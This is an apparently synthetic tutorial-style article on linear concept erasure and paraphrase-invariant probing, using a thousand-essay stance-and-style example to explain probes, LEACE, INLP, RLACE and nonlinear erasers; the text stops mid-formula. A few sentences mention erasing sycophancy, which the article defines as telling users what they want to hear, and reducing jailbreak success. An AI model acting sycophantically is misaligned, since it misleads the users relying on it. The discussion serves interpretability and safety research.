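# Linear Concept Erasure and Paraphrase-Invariant Probing: Separating a Stance from the Style It Is Written In

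## Directions, probes and correlated style in text

Linear concept erasure and paraphrase-invariant probing are two families of methods for separating one property of a text from another inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Such a model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers is often enough to tell whether a film review is favourable or whether a noun is masculine or feminine. Erasure removes an unwanted property by projection, which flattens the numbers along one direction. Paraphrase-invariant probing looks for what stays the same in the numbers when the text is reworded. Researchers need these methods because properties of text are often correlated. If people who favour a policy also tend to write formally, an attempt to measure their stance can end up measuring formality instead.

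### Stance, style and a thousand essays

Stance is the position a text takes on a stated question, such as whether to support a policy. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the labels favor, against and none. Stance can differ from emotional tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

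Style is harder to define. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) finds no consensus on a definition, and points out that expecting to paraphrase a text into any style at will means treating style and content as independent. In *Does It Capture STEL?*, Wegmann and Nguyen (2021) use a broad notion of style as how something is said, as opposed to what is said. Their test sentences include "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?", which differ greatly in formality but hardly in content. Here style means wording in the ordinary sense, that is, formality, tone, length and format.

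The target is the property an analyst wants to measure or keep, and the nuisance is the property the analyst wants to ignore or remove. These labels depend on the task: a teacher marking pupils on formal register would treat style as the target and opinions as the nuisance. From here on, the target is stance and the nuisance is style.

Now take 1,000 essays on some policy.

| | Formal | Casual | Total |
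|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Against the policy | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The stance s is +1 for an essay that supports the policy and −1 for one that opposes it. The style t is +1 for formal and −1 for casual. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Both means are zero because s and t are each +1 for 500 essays and −1 for the other 500, so the covariance is the average of s × t. That product is +1 for the 900 essays in the two large groups and −1 for the other 100, which gives (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Both standard deviations are 1, so ρ is also 0.8.

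Stance and style are also linked in real writing, though usually less strongly. Li, Gee and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Homophily, Language Coordination, and Analytical Thinking in Web-Based Conversations About Vaccines*, scored about 15,000 Reddit comments on a 100-point scale that rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, adverbs and negations, which mark a more informal and personal style. Vaccine opponents' comments scored about 13 points higher than supporters' comments. The link seems to run the other way in Japan, as far as ease of reading can stand in for informality. *An Analysis of the Readability of Public-Facing Information* cites a study in which messages against influenza vaccination were easier to read than messages for it, and *Readability Assessment of HPV Vaccination and Cervical Cancer Information* reports the same pattern for HPV vaccination.

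The link between style and political stance is also inconsistent. The conclusions of a study of 381,609 political speeches had to be toned down in an *Expression of Concern*. The remaining finding is that politicians in culturally liberal parties tend to use more complex language than those in culturally conservative ones, with no systematic difference between the economic left and right. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) found that vocabulary differed significantly with political leaning in posts about COVID-19, but not in posts about the COP26 climate summit or Ukraine. The correlation therefore depends on the collection of texts, and a measuring tool that has learned it from one collection may fail on another.

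### Representations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every word or piece of a word. This vector is called a representation or activation. To get one vector for a whole essay, researchers usually take the vector at the final position or average over all positions. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) examined seven models, whose vectors were between 768 and 4,096 numbers long. The same essay has a different vector at every layer, so researchers need to specify the layer when they make a claim about "the representation".

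Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction is an arrow in that space. To get a point's score along the arrow, we multiply each of the point's numbers by the matching number in the arrow and add the results. For example, if a model represents each essay with only two numbers, an essay at (2, 1) has a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which has length one.

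The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode many properties as directions. An early sign was that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", suggesting that a single direction stood for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by treating a representation h as a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept in the text. For the essays, h would be roughly s × a + t × b + everything else, where s and t scale a stance direction a and a style direction b.

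This is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A circle spans two dimensions, so removing it means removing two directions together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the strong claim that every feature has its own clean direction is almost certainly false for current architectures, but notes that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

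*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that the hypothesis can be tested only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. In one of its examples, a small model of the board game Othello, researchers got only 62 to 75% accuracy when they looked for a direction separating black pieces from white ones, but 99% when they looked for one separating "my piece" from "your piece". The survey also lists political perspective, liberal against conservative, among the features for which researchers have found directions. This makes it reasonable to look for a stance direction, but it doesn't show that any given direction is the right one.

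### Probes and their scores

The usual tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They ran labelled examples through a trained network, recorded the representation h at each layer, and fitted a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to each layer's representations without changing the network. W is a table of weights, b is a set of constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probe scores each example along one direction and applies a cut-off. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block measured.

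Unlike accuracy, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where one puts the cut-off. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) shows that in medical ratings this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. For the essays, it is the probability that a randomly chosen supporting essay ranks above a randomly chosen opposing one. Suppose a probe gives three supporting essays scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two opposing essays 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

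### Class means, covariance and projection

An even simpler way to get a direction is to average the representations in each class and draw an arrow from one class mean to the other. Suppose the two numbers in each essay's representation were its stance code and its style code. Then 450 supporting essays are at (1, 1) and 50 are at (1, −1), so their mean is (1, 0.8). The mean of the opposing essays is (−1, −0.8). The arrow from the opposing mean to the supporting mean is (2, 1.6), which has a large style component even though the stance number alone would sort the essays perfectly.

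The covariance with s is 1 for the stance number and 0.8 for the style number, each half the gap between the class means in that coordinate, so the covariances point in the same direction as the gap. More generally, *LEACE* (2023), which presents an erasure method of that name, proves that the class means coincide exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the class labels. In that case no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, a condition known as linear guardedness.

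Orthogonal projection removes a direction from a point by multiplying a unit-length arrow in that direction by the point's score along it, then subtracting the result from the point. The essay at (2, 1) scored 2.0 along (0.6, 0.8), so its projection is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and this is the closest point to the original that scores zero. A projection's kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero, here the line along (0.6, 0.8). Its range is the set of possible results, here the line through the origin at right angles to the kernel. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, projected vectors still have 4,096 numbers, but the essays can no longer differ along the removed direction.

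### How a probe can reach 90% on style alone

A rule could ignore what an essay argues and guess "for" whenever the writing is formal. It would be right about 450 supporting essays and 450 opposing ones, so its accuracy would be 90%. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, would also be 0.90.

The existence of such a rule does not prove that a probe would learn it, but style may well be easier to detect than stance, because formality shows in nearly every sentence, while stance can depend on a single "not" or an ironic aside. Suppose the style coordinate is exact, but the stance coordinate is the stance code plus normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A probe fitted by least squares then puts a weight of 0.26 on the stance coordinate and 0.59 on the style coordinate. The table gives the expected accuracy of three rules on the 1,000 essays and on a new set with 250 essays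 in each of the four groups.

| Rule | All 1,000 essays | The 900 whose style matches their side | The 100 whose style does not | New set, 250 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style coordinate only | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Noisy stance coordinate only | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Least-squares probe on both | 91% | 99.9% | 11% | 56% |

The rule that uses only stance has the lowest accuracy on the original essays, so anyone choosing between probes by overall accuracy would reject the one that measures the target. The usual test on a random fifth of the essays would not prevent this mistake, because that fifth has the same nine-to-one mix as the rest. The problem appears only in the 100 mismatched essays or in a new collection with a different mix.

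Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found a similar problem with real essays. They trained probes to predict the proficiency of language learners from 6,049 texts in nine corpora, and scored them by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.587 on a random held-out fifth of the texts, but this score did not show how much worse they would do on an unfamiliar corpus. When the researchers withheld a whole corpus from training and tested on that, the average dropped to 0.379, only 0.043 above a baseline that used just essay length, sentence length and word length. They attributed the drop to corpus-specific properties such as topic and language. Shortcuts may not account for all of it, since five of the nine corpora were the only ones in their language, and a probe may do worse on a new language for other reasons.

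Balancing the classes does not prevent a probe from relying on correlated features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and found that they often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept. The essays above are also balanced, with 500 in each class.

Low scores need the same caution. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends on the shape of the representations, the share of inputs that contain relevant evidence and the sample size, so a probe that finds nothing may be too weak. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that even when a probe can decode a property, the model may not rely on that property to produce its output.

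### Remove the style, or vary it

An analyst who suspects that a stance probe is picking up style can try to remove the style direction from the representations and then test whether a probe can still predict stance. However, this may also remove information about stance, because formal writing is correlated with support for the policy. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe a similar problem with a classifier that screens CVs. Erasing gender from its representations may also harm its ability to predict profession, because some professions are strongly correlated with gender in real data.

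The alternative is to change the texts instead of the representations. One can rewrite each formal essay casually and each casual essay formally, keeping the argument fixed, and look for a probe whose score stays the same. This works only if the rewriting preserves the argument. Wegmann and Nguyen's sentence pairs suggest that people can change formality and leave the content nearly intact, but according to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, changing other attributes, such as sentiment, tends to damage the content.

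Both approaches start from texts in which stance and style agree nine times out of ten. Can either one recover the stance without the style, and what would an analyst need to know besides the essays and their labels to tell whether it had?

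## What it means to erase a concept linearly

Anyone who removes style from a set of representations needs a way to tell whether it is gone. An early attempt to remove gender from word vectors shows how a weak test can mislead. Word vectors, used in older language software, give each word one list of numbers regardless of context. They reflected stereotypes, with the vector for "nurse" closer to feminine words than to masculine ones. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of gendered words, found the main direction along which the words in a pair differed, and projected it out of the vector for every word that is not gendered by definition. They measured a word's bias by its score along a gender direction, so the projection more or less guaranteed that the measured bias would disappear.

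Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the projection. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, as measured before the projection, and ran k-means, which groups points by closeness, on their projected vectors. The two groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the projection. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98% before the projection.

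Besides the problem of curved boundaries, the direction from ten word pairs had missed much of the information that a linear classifier could use. K-means draws a flat boundary between two groups, so a linear classifier could have separated most of these words too. A better test therefore has to cover every direction at once.

### The definition and its proof

Linear guardedness, the condition from *LEACE*, is a test of whether a concept has been linearly erased. A linear predictor turns a representation x into b + Wx, with weights W and constants b. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer.

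Representations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss that never goes below zero, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. With 500 formal essays and 500 casual ones, the best constant for cross-entropy is a probability of one half for every essay, which costs ln 2, or about 0.69. Three other conditions are equivalent to this one:

- The mean representation is the same in every class.
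- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the class labels.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class (statistical parity).

Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the mean of its inputs. If the formal essays have mean μ, its average prediction on them is b + Wμ. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two predictions to any number, its average loss on these essays is at least the loss at that average prediction. The same holds for the casual essays if their mean is also μ. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant that gives b + Wμ for every essay, and so no better than the best constant.

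To illustrate the inequality with numbers, suppose a predictor gives one formal essay a score of +2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability of being formal, and another formal essay a score of −2.2, which corresponds to 10%. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. Scoring both essays 0 would reduce the average to 0.69, because the confident mistake raises the loss more than the confident correct prediction lowers it.

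The converse can be proved using cross-entropy alone. If no linear predictor beats the best constant, then moving the weights slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero there. For class k, this slope is the average of (p − z)x, where p is the predicted probability of the class and z is 1 for its members and 0 otherwise. The best constant sets p to the class's share of the data, so the slope is p × (overall mean − class mean). Since p is above zero, the two means must be equal.

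The remaining conditions are also equivalent to equal class means. The covariance between a coordinate and z is p × (class mean − overall mean) in that coordinate, so it is zero exactly when the means agree. A linear predictor's average output in a class is its output at the class mean, so equal means give equal average outputs. Conversely, the predictor that returns x has equal average outputs only if the means are equal.

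Erasure therefore requires one calculation rather than a check against every possible classifier. A linear map guards the concept exactly when it sends the covariances between the coordinates and the labels to zero. For a concept with two classes, these covariances form a single direction, even in a vector of 4,096 numbers. The map's kernel must contain that direction, but the condition doesn't fix its range. The LEACE formula chooses the range that changes the representations as little as possible. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the means, but it can fail on other data.

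### A cluster inside a ring

Linear guardedness is much weaker than statistical independence. If representations are independent of style, formal and casual essays have the same distribution of representations, so even a nonlinear classifier can do no better than guessing. Guardedness requires only that the two distributions have the same mean.

Suppose that formal essays are all much alike, while casual ones differ from them in every possible way. In two dimensions, 500 formal essays might lie within 0.3 of the origin, with their mean at (0, 0), and 500 casual essays might be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 3 centred on the origin. The casual mean is then also (0, 0). Because the two means are equal, the representations guard style, and no linear predictor can get its cross-entropy below 0.69. But a nonlinear rule that labels an essay casual if it is more than 1 unit from the origin,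 and formal otherwise, classifies all 1,000 correctly.

Even a straight line does better than chance here if we measure accuracy instead of a convex loss. If we draw a vertical line at 0.3, just to the right of the cluster, and label everything beyond it casual, we classify all 500 formal essays and about 234 of the casual ones correctly, for an accuracy of 73%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. It counts a casual essay on the far side of the ring the same as any other mistake, whereas a convex loss penalises that essay more the further it lies on the wrong side of the line. Statistical parity has the same limitation, because it equalises the average score across classes but not the share of essays above a cut-off.

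Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, yet its cross-entropy of 0.67 is barely below that of a coin toss. They therefore give a second definition of guardedness, based on accuracy. Suppose the data has equal numbers of formal and casual essays, and no linear classifier can guess style more than 2 percentage points above chance. Then the rates at which any two-way linear stance classifier answers "for" on formal and casual essays can differ by at most 4 points.

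### How a second classifier can recover the concept

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that even when linear classifiers cannot find a concept in the representations, the predictions of a linear classifier trained on those representations can reveal it if that classifier has more than two classes. Researchers had assumed that this could not happen.

Their counterexample has four clusters. The formal essays are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the casual ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with equal numbers at each point, so both styles have a mean of (0, 0). Training a linear classifier with one class per cluster can produce the weights 5 × (1, 1), 5 × (−1, 1), 5 × (−1, −1) and 5 × (1, −1). An essay at (1, 1) then gets the scores 10, 0, −10 and 0, which softmax turns into a probability of more than 0.999 for the first class. Essays at the other three points get the same probability for their own classes.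 A second linear classifier can then add the probabilities of the first and third classes and subtract the other two, which gives almost exactly +1 for every formal essay and −1 for every casual one.

The leak comes from softmax. The four raw scores are linear in x, so they guard style as well as x did, but softmax is nonlinear and lets a linear classifier detect the corner. Processing data can never add information about a concept, but it can make existing information usable by a weaker classifier. Guardedness can therefore be lost, because it only concerns what linear classifiers can predict.

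Ravfogel and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took representations of the biographies from BERT, an early Google language model, and linearly removed gender until linear classifiers predicted it with accuracy at most 2% above always guessing the majority gender. They then trained classifiers whose predicted classes would reveal as much as possible about gender, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers, which aren't trained to reveal gender, may reveal far less. For pairs of real professions, the predicted profession revealed much less about gender than the original representations did.

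They proved that predictions cannot leak the concept when there are two classes, but only if the representations also guard it against classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities. Equal means do not ensure this, as the straight cut through the ring shows. The proof does not cover stance detection with a third label for "none".

### Nonlinear erasers

One way to erase a ring with a linear method is to add a coordinate first. If each essay in the example also had its squared distance from the centre as a third number, the mean of that number would be less than 0.1 for the formal essays and 9 for the casual ones, so a linear method could detect the concept. Kernel methods generalise this idea. A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors, in effect comparing them after adding many such coordinates, sometimes infinitely many.

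*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) trains a projection to remove gender in this larger space while a classifier is trained to predict it. A small neural network is then trained to map the result back to the original space. Before erasure, every classifier tested could predict gender from word vectors with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But the erasure largely failed against other classifiers. When the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a classifier with identical settings scored 59%, while a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser had used. Low accuracy from one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

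More recent methods try to make whole distributions match. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measure the difference between two classes as the distance between their means in a kernel's feature space. With a suitable kernel, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes this distance while keeping a number of dimensions the user chooses. Running LEACE before LEOPARD generally erased more of the concept than LEOPARD alone at the same number of dimensions.

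On Bias in Bios, keeping 150 dimensions cut a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Its accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A test on tweets comes closer to separating stance from style, because the concept to erase was dialect (African-American or Standard American English) and the one to preserve was sentiment. LEOPARD cut accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

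Part of this loss comes from using a projection. In the cluster-and-ring example, the ring is wider than the cluster along every line through the centre, so removing a single direction would not hide the difference. LEOPARD would have to discard both dimensions, along with any other information in them.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) adjusts each vector individually instead of applying the same projection to all the data. It is based on the idea that real representations occupy only a small, structured region of the space, and that edits which leave this region damage other information. The method trains a small neural network to detect the concept, then uses it to find the direction in which to move each vector to make the concept harder to detect. It keeps only the part of that move that lies along directions in which neighbouring real vectors also vary, and limits its length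 to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. It repeats this many times and retrains the detector every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a step that removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances.

The researchers tested it in 119 settings, 80 with images and 39 with text. The text settings covered 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers measured leakage as how much more accurate a new neural network was than always guessing the majority class, and damage as the loss of accuracy on a second property, such as profession. One baseline was the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which minimises the statistical dependence between representations and the unwanted attribute.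 The table shows mean leakage in percentage points for the text settings, and the number of settings in which each method stayed within the damage limit.

| Method | Damage of at most 1 point | Damage of at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39 of 39) | 4.0 (39 of 39) |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to neighbouring directions | 5.7 (20 of 39) | 9.8 (30 of 39) |
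| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (37 of 39) |

MANCE++ leaked the least, and much of its advantage comes from the restriction to neighbouring directions. Its lead over Obliviator is harder to judge, because in another comparison in the same paper Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings. Results also differed between concepts, which the averages for LEACE don't show. Linear methods were enough to erase sycophancy, while gender, which is strongly correlated with profession, was the hardest concept to erase. MANCE++ brought gender down to chance in only 3 of the 13 models when damage to profession was limited to 1 point, and in 12 when the limit was 5 points.

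Avitan and colleagues note that their measurements use one fixed type of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. The kernel results make this a serious reservation, although MANCE retrains its own detector as it runs.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham combine erasure with steering, which changes a concept in the representations instead of removing it. They train an encoder to turn a representation x into a new vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept's label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between z and the concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to contain it. To steer, they give the decoder a different label.

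On BERT's representations of the biographies, this method reduced accuracy on gender to about 56% and kept accuracy on profession at about 74%. At the same level of leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could also use the profession labels. When the method was used to steer a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, away from toxic text, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Three other steering methods reached 0.076 to 0.095 at a similar level of relevance to the prompt.

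If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then z provably keeps as much information about x as any representation without the concept can. The proof assumes that x combines the concept with remaining content that is independent of it. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses.

### What perfect erasure can keep

Several results suggest that no nonlinear eraser will work in every case. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. The reasoning is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and in the worst case a representation could store the concept in encrypted form.

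Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, similarly show that harmful concepts in chatbots can be erased without harming the model's useful abilities in linear settings, but that this is infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. Nonlinear erasure may still succeed on particular data, as the MANCE figures suggest. Yang, Chen and colleagues change the model instead of the eraser, rewriting its training data so that it first identifies any unsafe concept in a request and then decides how to respond. This makes the boundary between harmful and harmless representations simpler and linear erasure more effective. It significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

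A different limit applies even with unlimited computing power. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as statistical independence between the concept A and the new representation. It proves that the new representation can then keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X, where H(X|A) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. The proof assumes finitely many possible representations and no overlap between the classes, and the limit is not always reachable.

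For the thousand essays, suppose each representation X consists of only the stance s and the style t. Given the style, the stance splits 90:10, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. The stance label on its own has one bit of entropy, so a perfect eraser cannot keep all of it. An eraser that kept one bit of information about X would leak at least 0.53 bits about style.

The 0.47 bits may contain no information about stance. The only way to reach the limit without adding random noise is to keep the product s × t, which is +1 when an essay's style matches its side. The match rate is 90% among formal, casual, supporting and opposing essays alike, so the product gives no information about either style or stance.

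The product also meets both conditions set by Simai and colleagues. It is independent of style, and a decoder that knows the style can multiply the two to recover the stance. Their assumption about the remaining content also holds if we treat the product as that content. Yet if we steer a formal supporting essay by giving the decoder the label "casual", the result is a casual essay that opposes the policy, because the method preserves the match between stance and style instead of the stance.

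Random noise helps only a little. Any stance classifier that answers "for" equally often for formal and casual essays can be at most 60% accurate on this collection. If it answers "for" half the time, it does so for 250 of the 500 formal essays. Since 450 of those essays are for the policy, it misses at least 200 supporters. Among the casual essays, it must wrongly label at least 200 opponents as supporters. That makes at least 400 mistakes in 1,000 essays, and no other rate of "for" answers does better. This limit comes from the mix of essays. In a collection with 250 essays for each combination of stance and style, a classifier that got every stance right would also answer "for" equally often for both styles.

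## How the erasing projection is computed

A linear map erases a concept exactly when it maps the covariances between the coordinates and the concept's labels to zero. Before *LEACE* proved this in 2023, researchers used other methods to choose which directions to remove, and sometimes removed hundreds when one would have been enough.

To compare the methods, suppose an essay's representation has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. x₂ is the style code t, which is +1 for formal and −1 for casual. x₁ is t + n, where n is noise with mean 0 and variance 3. The noise is independent of style and stands for everything else the representation contains.

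Both coordinates have a covariance of 1 with t, so the kernel must contain the direction (1, 1). Ideally, an eraser would remove t and leave n unchanged. The usual measure of damage is the mean squared change, the average squared distance between the original and edited representations. Replacing every representation with (0, 0) would hide style completely, but the mean squared change would be 5, because x₁ has variance 4 and x₂ has variance 1.

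### Removing one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project every representation orthogonally onto the classifier's nullspace, which makes that classifier useless.
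3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing the majority class.

With two classes, each round removes one direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones.

In the example, a least-squares predictor of style puts all its weight on x₂, because x₂ equals the style code and x₁ adds only noise. The first round therefore sets x₂ to zero. But x₁ still contains t, and its correlation with style is 0.5, so a second round removes x₁ as well. INLP ends up at (0, 0) and loses all of n. The second round is needed because a good predictor gives no weight to redundant evidence, so that evidence remains after the predictor's direction is removed.

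INLP did much better than hand-picked directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words. At first, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. Removing the differences between ten pairs of gendered words reduced its accuracy only to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds it was 49.3%, although a small neural network could still separate the groups with 85% accuracy.

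Erasure reduced accuracy more when the concept was correlated with the task. In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues removed dialect from the representations that a classifier used to judge whether tweets were happy or sad. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy on sentiment fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English (a correlation of 0.6), accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The original classifier had become more accurate as the correlation rose, so part of this drop may have come from losing the ability to use dialect to predict sentiment.

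### An adversarial game

A more direct approach is to look for the projection that makes even the best predictor do badly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a linear predictor and an orthogonal projection that may remove only k directions. The predictor's weights θ should make the total loss on the projected data as small as possible, and the projection P should make it as large as possible:

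min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(label, prediction from θ · Px)

They solved the game exactly for linear regression. The best single direction to remove is the covariance between the representations and the labels, which is (1, 1) in the example. INLP removes the direction of the best regression weights, which differs from the covariance direction when the coordinates have unequal variances or are correlated.

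For classifiers there is no such formula, and a search is awkward because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. The RLACE method therefore searches over all such averages, which form a set called the Fantope. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. RLACE alternates between a small step that improves the predictor and a small step that changes P to make the predictor worse, then moves P back to the nearest point in the Fantope.

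The researchers compared the methods on BERT's representations of the online biographies in Bias in Bios, after compressing each vector to 300 numbers. Chance accuracy for predicting gender is again 53.5%.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
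| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

*Null It Out* had concluded that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but RLACE removed it from GloVe and BERT by erasing one direction. The large count came from the procedure, and *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) makes the general point that such counts do not measure a concept's dimension. In the small example, if we describe the same essays by x₁ − x₂ and x₂, INLP finishes in one round without changing n, because those coordinates are n and t.

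### Class means and covariances

With two classes, the covariance direction points from one class mean to the other. Computing it doesn't require a game or any training. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing this direction and called the method mean projection. With more classes, mean projection removes one direction fewer than the number of classes.

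They also explained why INLP needs so many rounds. It often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The resulting direction depends on the points at the edge of the gap and may ignore the rest, whereas a mean uses every point. In their tests, a single mean projection removed gender from GloVe about as well as the 10 to 15 rounds INLP needed.

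INLP raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following mean projection with random projections, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender. An experimenter who used INLP to find out what gender contributes would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

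Mean projection can fail when a few extreme vectors pull a class mean away from most of the class's members. The projection still makes the class means coincide, but a linear classifier may label many points correctly, as with the cluster and the ring. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed using a kind of median instead, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also handles concepts with several labels. SAL makes a table of the covariance of every coordinate with every label. Singular value decomposition of this table then finds the direction that covaries most with the labels, then the direction at right angles to it that covaries next most, and so on. The user removes the top k directions, and can choose k by stopping when the next covariance is below some fraction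 of the largest.

According to *LEACE*, SAL guarantees linear guardedness if it removes every direction that has non-zero covariance with the concept, and it is the same as mean projection when a single two-valued number encodes the concept. But on GloVe, removing one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. Centred data with two classes have only one direction with non-zero covariance, so the first direction removed was probably close to the average of all the word vectors and had little to do with gender.

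In the small example, SAL and mean projection both remove (1, 1) by orthogonal projection, which gives (n/2, −n/2) with a mean squared change of 3.5. This removes style, but it also halves the noise in x₁ and adds noise of −n/2 to x₂, which had none.

### LEACE

LEACE drops the requirement that the projection be orthogonal. It looks for the matrix P and constant vector b that

minimise the average of ‖Px + b − x‖², subject to Cov(Px + b, z) = 0,

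where z contains the concept's labels. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

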